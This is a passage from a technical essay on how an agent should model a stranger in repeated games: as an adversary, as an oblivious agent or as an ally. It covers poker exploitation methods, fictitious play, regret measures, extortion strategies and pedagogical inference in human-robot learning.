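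In the stag hunt, the set is a range of probabilities that the stranger will hunt stag. The rule is maximin if the range runs from 0 to 1, and ordinary expected utility if it is a single probability. A modeller whose range is 0.8 to 0.95 values stag at 4 × 0.8, or 3.2, and hunts it. A modeller whose range is 0.6 to 0.98 values stag at 4 × 0.6, or 2.4, and hunts hare, although it would have hunted stag if it had used the midpoint of its range, 0.79.

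From 2020 onwards, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on AI alignment theory, extended this approach to agents that learn over time and called the result infra-Bayesianism. They assume that an agent can rarely have an exact model of its world, especially one that contains other agents as complex as itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be incomplete. It is a set of environments that share whatever the hypothesis specifies and may differ in everything else. The agent plans as if an adversary called Murphy (after Murphy's law) will pick the worst of these environments.

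Suppose the modeller's hypothesis is that the stranger hunts stag on even-numbered days, with nothing specified about odd days. Murphy will make the stranger hunt hare on any odd day when the modeller hunts stag. The modeller's best plan is to hunt stag on even days and hare on odd days, which guarantees an average of 3.5 a day instead of the 3 from always hunting hare. An ordinary Bayesian would also have to assign probabilities to what the stranger does on odd days.

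If the agent updated every environment in the set by Bayes' rule as it learned, then took the worst case afresh, it could abandon a plan that it had correctly judged best at the start. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by recording, for each environment, the payoff the agent expected from events that didn't happen. Even with this rule, worst-case planning doesn't protect an agent whose true environment lies outside the set.

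### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues wanted to exploit weak poker programs without becoming easy to exploit themselves. They first tried plain best responses. They watched a program play, typically for five million hands, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and computed the most profitable reply to those frequencies. These replies won heavily against the programs they were built for but usually lost to the others.

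Their remedy, restricted Nash response, is meant for a modeller that has studied an old version of its opponent and suspects that the new version is a little different. The modeller might guess that the opponent will play 75 per cent of hands as before. The game is then altered so that, before each hand, a hidden chance event forces the opponent to play as the model predicts with probability p, here 0.75, and otherwise lets it play however it likes. An equilibrium solver finds the modeller's best strategy for this altered game, in which the free opponent does as much damage as it can.

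In matching pennies the calculation fits on one line. Let the model be an opponent that shows heads 70 per cent of the time, and let m be the modeller's bias towards heads, from 0 for a fair coin to 1 for always heads. The modeller expects 0.4m against the model and −m against a free opponent, which would always show tails. Altogether it expects

p × 0.4m − (1 − p) × m = (1.4p − 1)m

which is positive only when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Below that, the modeller should keep tossing its coin. In poker the shift is more gradual, because the modeller can lean towards the model in some situations and stay cautious in others.

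Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response unless it is also more exploitable. A strategy's exploitability is how far below the value of the game the worst opponent could push its payoff. The result holds because a strategy that earned more against the model, and did no worse against a free opponent, would earn more in the altered game, which is impossible when the restricted response is already a best response there.

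The table gives winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven programs they modelled, with p set so that exploitability was close to 100. The first figure in each cell is the result against the modelled program, and the second is the average over the seven other opponents, one of which was CFR5.

| Modelled program | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium play (CFR5) |
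|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |

Restricted responses avoid the heavy losses, but they don't dominate equilibrium play. The response to A60 wins six times as much from A60 as CFR5 does, but almost nothing from other opponents. It is the better choice only if A60, or a similar opponent, turns up often enough.

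A program that could switch between responses did better. Johanson and colleagues had a learning algorithm choose among four restricted responses in matches of 1,000 hands. It won more than near-equilibrium play did, even against two competition programs that none of the four responses had been designed for. When the algorithm chose among plain best responses instead, it did badly against those two programs.

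Damer and Gini apply the same trade-off to games that are not zero-sum in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, using the modeller's confidence in its prediction and how much loss it will tolerate. In the stag hunt, each attempt at stag risks 3, so a modeller that tolerates a loss of 0.3 a round could hunt stag one time in ten. Beside an ally, this would recover only a tenth of what maximin gives up.

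### Risking only the opponent's gifts

A strategy with an exploitability of 100 can lose 100 a hand throughout a match. Ganzfried and Sandholm at first conjectured that a player could not exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), they showed that a player can protect that value by risking only what the opponent has already lost through mistakes.

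They call the opponent's costly mistakes gifts. Folding the best possible hand is one example. More exactly, an opponent's strategy is a gift if the modeller has some equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. The modeller keeps a running total, k, which starts at zero and changes after each round:

k ← k + u(s, t) − v

Here, s is the strategy the modeller has just used, v is the value of the game, and t is the most damaging strategy the opponent could have been using, given the cards and actions the modeller saw. The modeller therefore doesn't count gains that came from lucky cards. In each round it may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most k, so in expectation it never risks more than it has gained.

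Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed three ways to use the total, k. The most aggressive, "risk what you've won in expectation", plays the best response to a model of the opponent among all strategies that risk no more than k. Another plays an equilibrium until k is large enough to cover the risk of a full best response. The third uses the gifts only in the last rounds.

Jeary and Turrini adapted all three methods to players that have only an approximate equilibrium, by replacing v with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. They tested the methods on a six-card version of Kuhn poker, a miniature game with one round of betting, in which the first player's value is about −0.061 a hand. They ran 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands for each pairing. Starting from a near-exact equilibrium, the boldest method won 0.270 a hand from an opponent that acted at random, compared with 0.141 for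 the equilibrium alone. The full-best-response method won 0.202 and the saving method 0.172. Another opponent played at random for 100 hands, then switched to a best response for the other 900. Against it, the boldest method still lost slightly less than equilibrium play, 0.035 a hand compared with 0.041.

Some weak opponents give no gifts. In matching pennies, flipping a fair coin averages exactly 0 against everyone, so an opponent that shows heads 70 per cent of the time never adds to k, and the modeller never gets to exploit it. The same problem arises in the stag hunt, where hunting hare always yields 3, so the modeller never has winnings to risk on hunting stag.

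### A small stake and a fixed budget

Müller and colleagues get round this by letting the modeller risk a small loss. Their algorithm mixes the maximin strategy with a learner, an algorithm that gradually shifts towards whatever has worked well. The learner starts with a tiny share of the mixture. When maximin's estimated results are poor compared with those of some alternative, the algorithm doubles that share and restarts the learner.

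The expected loss stays small because the algorithm doubles the amount it risks only after a phase succeeds. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, phase k can lose at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ relative to maximin, and it ends only once it has gained at least that much. After three phases, the algorithm is therefore at least 7 ahead (1 + 2 + 4), and it can lose at most 8 in the fourth. The total expected loss never exceeds 1, however long the match. Against an exploitable opponent whose play doesn't react to the modeller, winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, the algorithm won steadily against an opponent that bluffed whenever it held the lowest card, while the equilibrium strategy won nothing against the same opponent.

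The proof requires a safe strategy that uses every action with some probability. Flipping a fair coin qualifies, so this modeller can exploit the opponent that favours heads, but hunting hare every time does not. Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Tor Lattimore showing that no algorithm can provide both guarantees in general when the safe strategy is a single action and the player sees only its own payoffs.

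Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, also build on restricted Nash response. Their program counts an opponent's habit as a weakness only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from equilibrium play. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p and, before using one, calculates exactly how much the worst possible opponent could win against it. The program rejects any response for which that amount exceeds a set limit.

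They tried this on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with 24 flawed opponents, 800 hands against each and a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. The program ended up winning 0.209 chips a hand on average. A rival method, which switched to a full best response only after profit was proven, won 0.034. Mixing a best response with equilibrium play won slightly more, 0.227, but at one point had an exploitability of 2.04. Li and Huang also set up an opponent that displayed a weakness as bait and then punished the response. It won 0.009 chips a hand from their program and 1.25 from the same program without a budget. Over 36,000 hands in three games, hostile opponents never pushed the expected loss past the calculated limit.

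The limit applies to each hand, though, so in principle losses can add up over a long match in a way that Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule forbids. The program was also slow to find small weaknesses spread across many of an opponent's decisions. It exploited only one of 12 such opponents in 800 hands, and seven of the 12 in 5,000 hands.

Other recent poker programs learn to exploit opponents through training, with no calculated limit on how much they could lose. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports that its program nearly breaks even against equilibrium play at Leduc hold'em. This suggests the program is generally strong, but an equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would do in the worst case.

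### Which behaviours are credible

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, assuming that the other player is hostile can also make it hostile. Constant defection guarantees at least 1 a round, which is more than Trigger guarantees, so a maximin player always defects. A co-player using Trigger then defects in response, and the maximin player earns less than it would have by playing Trigger too.

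The usual reply is that a cautious modeller need only guard against behaviour it finds credible. Ganzfried makes this precise by assuming that opponents are rational with a set probability and might otherwise do anything. If the other hunter is rational with probability r and otherwise does whatever is worst for the modeller, hunting stag is worth 4r to the modeller, and two such hunters can settle on stag once r reaches three quarters.

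But r is a prior, and so is the p in restricted Nash response. A modeller that computes a restricted response with p at 0.75 gives probability 0.75 to an oblivious type that plays as the model predicts and 0.25 to an adversary. Using Gilboa and Schmeidler's set requires less, since the modeller doesn't have to weigh the distributions in it against one another, but it still has to decide which distributions to include. In the stag hunt, whether the lower limit is 0.6 or 0.8 determines what the modeller does. Leaving a distribution out of the set is a stronger commitment than giving it a low probability, because an excluded distribution has no influence on the decision.

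Suppose two hunters will meet 100 times, and one of them, the modeller, considers a trial plan of hunting stag until the stranger first hunts hare, then hunting hare for the rest of the match. Compared with hunting hare throughout, this gains 100 with an ally and loses at most 3 with anyone else, so a modeller who thought that one stranger in thirty was an ally should try it. A modeller with no prior might reach the same conclusion by comparing how far each plan could fall short of the best fixed choice in hindsight, which is 100 for hare throughout and 3 for the trial. But the trial's shortfall is limited to 3 only if the stranger is either an ally or an adversary who always hunts hare. If the stranger hunts hare on the first day and stag on the other 99, the trial falls 99 short, so its worst case is almost as bad as that of hunting hare throughout. The modeller has to judge whether such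 a stranger is worth considering.

The zero-sum methods fare better on this point. Ganzfried and Sandholm's floor holds for every possible opponent. Jeary and Turrini's players start with a prior about how the opponent plays, given the weight of five imaginary hands, but it affects only how they use their gifts. As Li and Huang put it, a mistaken model can reduce such a player's gains but not its safety. In the stag hunt, the modeller must risk some of its guaranteed payoff of 3 to gain anything from an ally, and maximin gives it no reason to take that risk.

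## The case for assuming an oblivious agent

A modeller that assumes a stranger is oblivious predicts what the stranger will do almost entirely from the stranger's past behaviour, which maximin ignores. It then chooses the best response to that prediction.

Most of what an agent deals with is oblivious to it. The weather doesn't depend on whether someone brought an umbrella, and a commuter choosing a route shares the roads with thousands of drivers who don't know which road she will take. Learning is also easy when nothing reacts to the agent. A modeller that has spent a month hunting hare beside an oblivious stranger can use all its observations to predict what will happen if it hunts stag instead, because the stranger's behaviour won't change in response.

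### Fictitious play

The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown described in a Rand Corporation report in 1949 and published in 1951. The modeller counts how often the other player has taken each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities and plays a best response to them.

Suppose a stranger in the stag hunt has a 90% chance of hunting stag each round, whatever the modeller does. The modeller should hunt stag when the stranger has done so in more than three quarters of past rounds. The modeller's first choice is arbitrary, and in this example it breaks ties by choosing hare.

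| Round | Stranger's record so far | Modeller hunts | Stranger hunts | Modeller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | hare | stag | 3 |
| 2 | 1 stag in 1 | stag | stag | 4 |
| 3 | 2 in 2 | stag | hare | 0 |
| 4 | 2 in 3 | hare | stag | 3 |
| 5 | 3 in 4 | hare | stag | 3 |
| 6 | 4 in 5 | stag | stag | 4 |

After six rounds the modeller has 17, one less than if it had hunted hare throughout. But as the record grows, a single hare changes the frequency of stag less and less, and that frequency settles near nine in ten. From then on the modeller hunts stag almost every time and averages about 3.6 a round, compared with 3 for maximin.

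Brown meant the method as a way to calculate solutions to zero-sum games, by imagining two players who each respond to the other's past actions. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas modern textbooks have them update simultaneously. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that either version converges to the value of any finite zero-sum game. Two players who each wrongly believe the other to be oblivious therefore end up choosing each action about as often as a maximin player would. Convergence can be slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, but *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved even a weakened form of this conjecture. Outside zero-sum games, the players' beliefs may never settle, as Lloyd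 Shapley showed with a game in which each player has three actions.

An opponent who knows the method can also exploit the modeller even when the frequencies converge. An exercise in the course notes *Approximating the Solution* has two players each choose 1 or 2. The modeller wins √2 from its opponent if both choose 1, wins 1 if both choose 2, and wins nothing otherwise. The value of this game to the modeller is about 0.59 a round. If the modeller uses fictitious play, the opponent can calculate its next choice and pick the other number, so the modeller wins nothing after the first round. Both players' frequencies still converge to their maximin strategies, so the frequencies alone don't reveal the problem.

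### No-regret learning

A modeller can avoid being this predictable by randomising. A popular method, known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, tracks G(a), the total that each action a would have earned so far against the other player's actual moves. It then chooses a with probability proportional to exp(η G(a)), where η sets how quickly it learns. If the stranger has hunted stag in nine of ten rounds, stag would have earned 36 and hare 30, so with η at 0.5 the modeller is about 20 times as likely to choose stag as hare.

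Theorists judge such methods by external regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the other player's actual moves and what the learner did earn:

R = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two players' moves in round t, u is the learner's payoff, and the sums run over all T rounds. A learner is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero over time, however the other player behaves. With a suitable η, Hedge's total regret grows only in proportion to √T.

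This guarantee extends to adversaries. The best single action against any mixture of moves an opponent has made does at least as well as the maximin strategy, so it earns at least the maximin value. A learner with little regret per round must therefore earn almost that much too. In the stag hunt, it gets about 3 a round in the long run from an adversary and about 3.6 from the stranger who favours stag. This protection is weaker than maximin's because the total shortfall can keep growing with √T. But a modeller who treats everyone as oblivious can do well against agents who are, and fall only slightly short of the maximin value per round against an adversary.

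### Tit-for-tat

The argument breaks down when the stranger reacts and the game is not zero-sum. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It did so well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the 1980s that it became the standard example of a reactive agent. (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the conditions they tried.)

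A modeller that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while one that always cooperates gets 3 every round. But the constant defector has no external regret, because external regret is calculated with tit-for-tat's moves held fixed. Nearly all of those moves were defections, and the best reply to a defection is to defect.

A learner in this game must defect almost always to keep its external regret low, because each time it cooperates, it adds at least 1 to its regret compared with constant defection. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) object in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that this rules out mutually reinforcing cooperation.

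Arora and colleagues argue that the comparison makes no sense when the opponent reacts to the learner, because it changes the learner's moves but keeps the opponent's responses to the original ones. An algorithm can then achieve low regret by provoking the opponent into punishing every action equally, in which case it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

### Policy regret

Policy regret, their alternative, compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start, including the reactions that action would have produced. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in round t after the learner has played a₁ to aₜ. In terms of payoffs rather than losses, policy regret is

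P = max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Against an oblivious agent this equals external regret. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank the constant plans in opposite orders.

| Modeller's plan | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every reactive opponent. Suppose an opponent singles out one action that the learner might play first. If the learner starts with that action, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it imposes none. The learner can't detect this rule until after its first move, which has already settled the outcome. Its expected policy regret therefore grows in proportion to the length of the match.

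The positive result covers opponents that remember only the last m moves, even if the learner doesn't know m. The learner divides the match into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and repeats a single action throughout each batch. At the end of a batch, an ordinary no-regret algorithm receives the average result as if it came from one round. If that algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

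τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, multiplied by τ because the learner repeats each mistake τ times. The second covers the first m rounds of each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch. The last term accounts for an incomplete batch at the end.

With tit-for-tat and batches of ten rounds, the totals are:

| Previous batch | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
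|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 30 | 14 |
| Defected | 27 | 10 |

With batches of three or more rounds, cooperating looks better whatever the learner did before, so an algorithm designed for oblivious agents learns to cooperate.

The drawback is slower learning. Policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T, or about 10,000 rather than 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) report in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that later work showed no method can improve on this rate when the learner sees only its own payoffs.

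The 2018 paper also shows that a learner can't always keep both kinds of regret low. In its example, an action earns 1/2 if it repeats the player's last two moves, 1 if it breaks a run of two identical moves, and 0 if the last two moves differed. Repeating one action earns 1/2 a round, the best long-run result. But the player could have earned 1 in every round by switching, so its external regret keeps growing.

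The conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms whose behaviour changes only gradually, such as Hedge, because low external regret then implies low policy regret. But both players can still do badly. Two Hedge learners in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting and earning 1 each per round. Neither has much policy regret, because constant cooperation would have earned only 0 from a partner who was learning to defect.

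### Extortion

Low policy regret doesn't prevent exploitation either. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that some strategies can force an unequal division of the gains from cooperation. A player's gain is its average payoff minus 1, the payoff per round from mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 3 ensures that its gain is three times the other player's.

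It needs to remember only the previous round. In the table below, E is the extortioner's payoff minus 1 and V is the victim's payoff minus 1.

| What happened in the last round | E | V | E − 3V | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
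| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is (E − 3V)/26, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13.

Press and Dyson used determinants to prove that the strategy works, but there is a shorter argument. The quantity (E − 3V)/26 is the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Cooperation can't go above 1 or below 0, so over a long match these changes must average out to zero. The average of E is therefore three times the average of V, whatever the victim does.

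If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back again with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The victim then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, or about 3.73. The victim would get 1 by always defecting, and Press and Dyson showed that full cooperation is the best it can do. They also simulated a victim that improved its score in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten plotted runs, the victim ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59, while the extortioner scored 3.94.

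This victim is less naive than a player that counts moves. It learns correctly that defecting brings retaliation, and it keeps its policy regret at zero by cooperating. Its mistake is to treat the extortioner's rule as given, when the extortioner may have chosen it because of how the victim learns. A Hedge learner would escape extortion by accident, because it would defect regardless and leave both players with a payoff of 1.

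Press and Dyson say that an extortioner's victim needs a theory of mind to do better. The victim has to consider that the extortioner might change its strategy, and refuse to cooperate until it does. Refusing lowers the extortioner's score by 2.73 points a round and the victim's by only 0.91. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped watching the game, the victim loses by refusing.

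Extortion is also less successful in a crowd. It works best against a single opponent that adapts and has nobody else to play with. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that tit-for-tat does not give in to an extortioner, because the pair falls into mutual defection. In a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran with about 20 strategies, an extortioner with a factor of 2 outscored its opponent in more matches than any other strategy except constant defection, but came second to last on total points.

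### Steering a no-regret learner

An opponent can also profit from a learner by influencing the record it learns from. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player picks a row and the other a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player 1 more than Up in either column, so a row player that treats the column player as oblivious settles on Down. The column player then learns to choose Left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player kept choosing Up, the column player would learn to choose Right and the row player would get 3.

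The row player can do better still by randomly choosing Up slightly more than a third of the time. Right remains the column player's best response, and the row player averages almost 3.67. The column player gets about 0.67, less than the 1 it got when the row player chose Down. The row player's Stackelberg value in this game is about 3.67, the most it can get by committing to a strategy that the column player then responds to. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player can come arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, per round, against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant in a certain technical sense.

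They also found games in which a player can do much better than the Stackelberg value if the learner favours whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, as Hedge does. In their example, the learner has three actions. The manipulator's payoff is listed first, and 0.01 stands for a very small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
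| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The manipulator wants to play Bottom while the learner chooses Right, but a learner that expected Bottom more than half the time would choose Middle. So in a match of 1,000 rounds the manipulator plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. A learner that always picks the action with the highest total goes through the following stages.

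| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

The learner chooses Left throughout the first half and switches to Right a few rounds into the second. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but it would have lost so much in the first half that its total stays below Right's until the end of the match. The manipulator earns nothing in the first half and 2 a round for most of the second, or about 1 a round overall. The learner earns about 0 and has no external regret, since no single action would have done better.

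It would have earned nearly 500 more by choosing Middle every time it chose Right. Theorists call this kind of regret swap regret. Some algorithms also keep it low, and Deng and colleagues proved that no opponent can get more than the Stackelberg value from them in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a zero-sum game.

In zero-sum games, the limit leaves little to exploit. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) give the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that would have been best to cover so far. A penalty taker who knows his rule can beat the value of the game, but everything she gains is part of his regret, so her total advantage grows no faster than that regret. They show that if the goalkeeper's records contain random errors, she can still gain on the order of √T under certain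 conditions.

In other games the gains can be large, but the best plan may be hard to find. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come close to the best sequence of moves against learners of this kind, even when given their exact rule. This gives the learner only weak protection, because the proof concerns the hardest cases in large games, whereas in the three-action game the manipulator only had to change its move once.

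### When the assumption is good enough

A modeller could try to learn how the stranger reacts, but this takes far more data. If there are k actions and the stranger remembers the last m of them, it could respond differently to each of kᵐ histories. With two actions and a memory of ten rounds there are 1,024 histories, and with five actions there are nearly ten million. Most would never come up in a match of ordinary length. If the stranger is oblivious, the effort of learning its responses to these histories is wasted, and so is the time a cautious learner spends repeating actions in batches.

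Assuming that other agents are oblivious is usually good enough when the modeller is too small or too anonymous for anyone to react to, or meets each stranger only once. It is also fairly safe in zero-sum games, as long as the modeller uses a randomised no-regret method rather than fictitious play. It is most dangerous in long matches with the same partner when both could gain by cooperating, or when the partner has had time to study how the modeller learns.

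A modeller that isn't sure which situation it is in can vary its own play and see whether the stranger's behaviour changes, as in Ortega and Legg's information test. How much it loses by testing depends on whether the stranger forgives. A modeller that has been defecting against tit-for-tat can try cooperating for three rounds. Tit-for-tat will start cooperating again after the first, and the modeller can then keep cooperating. If the stranger is instead an oblivious agent that always defects, the modeller loses 3 points over the three rounds.

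The opposite experiment can lose the modeller far more. Suppose the modeller and the stranger have both cooperated so far, with 100 rounds to go. The stranger might be an oblivious agent that always cooperates, or it might be playing Trigger, which responds to any defection by defecting in every later round. If the modeller defects from now on, it gets 500 from the oblivious cooperator but only 104 from Trigger, compared with 300 from either if it keeps cooperating. Defecting is worthwhile only if the modeller thinks the stranger has at least about an even chance of being oblivious. The two types have behaved identically so far, and the modeller can tell them apart only by defecting, which would end Trigger's cooperation for good.

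## The case for assuming an ally

A modeller that assumes a stranger is an ally can ask it for help, take its advice and leave part of a plan for it to complete. Neither maximin, which treats the stranger as a threat, nor fictitious play, which treats it as a source of data, gives the modeller a reason to ask it for anything.

In his blog post on the three kinds of player, Westover wants to consider the ally model more. He finds that assigning a high prior probability to other people being allies generally leads to more honesty and open communication, and probably to nicer interactions. He hopes it also reminds him that his own utility function has terms for other people. His example is a friend who talked to him when he was feeling bad and no fun to be with, even though the friend had to carry part of the conversation.

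Westover limits the claim, writing that the universe doesn't care about anyone and that large faceless organisations may not either. He asks readers only to seek the truth. He has noticed that he tends to underestimate how willing other people are to help him, and he advises anyone who suspects they have a similar bias to update their beliefs.

This is an argument about accuracy, so it gives someone who already judges other people correctly no reason to change. The nicer interactions are a benefit of the belief and don't show that it is true. But the belief can affect how much help a person gets, because an ally has no chance to solve a problem the person never mentions.

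### Plans that need an ally

Suppose a reward is in one of eight boxes and a stranger knows which. A modeller that opens a box at random finds the reward one time in eight. If the stranger is an ally, the modeller can ask where the reward is and find it every time. If the stranger is an adversary, it can make its answer worthless, so the modeller does no better than guessing. Asking an oblivious agent doesn't help, though the modeller might learn something by watching where it walks.

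Some plans fail completely without the other agent's help. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make onion soup and share the score. In one of their kitchens, neither cook can serve a dish alone. A cook who plans for the worst there can't guarantee any score, and an oblivious partner helps only if its habits happen to fit. A cook who assumes an ally has a reason to put onions within the partner's reach, because it expects the partner to make soup with them.

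### Learning from a helpful teacher

An ally also changes what the modeller can learn from a given observation. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who knows the right hypothesis, h, and picks an example, d, to help a learner find it:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the truth, and the parameter α sets how strong this preference is. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among examples that fit the hypothesis. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout. The learner applies Bayes' rule, taking into account that the teacher chose the example to help. The teacher's choice and the learner's inference depend on each other, so the calculation starts from randomly chosen examples and repeats until the answers stop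 changing.

One of their illustrations, the "line game", uses three squares in a row. A hidden segment covers one square or several adjacent ones, which gives six equally likely possibilities. The learner sees two of the squares, each marked as inside or outside the segment. Suppose the first square is inside and the third is outside. The segment must then be either the first square alone or the first two squares. If someone picked which two squares to show at random, these two segments are equally likely.

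A teacher would not have chosen the examples at random. The table shows the teacher's choices for both segments when α is 1 and the teacher expects the learner to treat the examples as random.

| Hidden segment | Pair the teacher could show | Learner's probability for the right segment | Chance the teacher shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First square | First in, second out | 1 | 2/5 |
| First square | Second out, third out | 1 | 2/5 |
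| First square | First in, third out | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| First two squares | First in, second in | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| First two squares | First in, third out | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| First two squares | Second in, third out | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A learner who knows this compares 1/3 with 1/5 and gives the two-square segment a probability of 5/8. If the segment were one square long, the teacher would probably have shown a pair that ruled out the two-square segment. If the teacher and learner each expect the other to reason this way, repeating the calculation moves the probability towards 1.

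People reason in roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues asked students to teach the position of a rectangle by marking points on a board. For points inside the rectangle, the students strongly favoured the corners, and for points outside, they strongly favoured the area just beyond the edges. In another experiment, 84 people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. The experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the choice was random, and separately varied which was true. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines drew the category more narrowly, whether or not one had.

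The learner also draws conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, which can make the learner miss things. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschool children a toy with four hidden functions. When an adult who seemed to know the toy deliberately demonstrated its squeaker, the children found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. They found 1.2 when the adult seemed to discover the squeak by accident, 1.3 when the adult broke off the lesson, and 1.15 with no demonstration. The children had good reason to stop looking, because a helpful teacher would have shown them everything worth knowing, but this teacher had held something back.

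### When the other agent isn't teaching

Robots that learn what people want face the same risk. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared two assumptions such a robot could make. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, meaning that she is oblivious to the robot and does what is best for her own goal. A pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses actions to teach the robot her goal.

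In their example, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the person takes the pavement. A robot that starts with an even prior and assumes the person is literal concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it. If the person was in fact literal and the grass was allowed, the second robot has ruled out the truth because of a random choice.

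Milli and Dragan proved that a mistake in this direction is never better than the opposite one. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff that the pair shares:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is a best response to H₁. The second holds because teaching would be pointless if the pedagogic person did worse with the literal robot than the literal person does. The third holds because R₀ is a best response to H₀. Assuming an ally who teaches therefore gives the best result of the four when that assumption is right and the worst when it is wrong. The ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are, though. A robot that was confident enough that the person was teaching could still do better on average by assuming so.

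Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each person walked across a grid with tiles of three colours, and the robots had to infer which colours were safe and which lost the walker two points. Half of the conditions favoured the literal robot by design, because participants earned points only for their own walk. In the other half, participants also earned the points a learner would score after watching them. The literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

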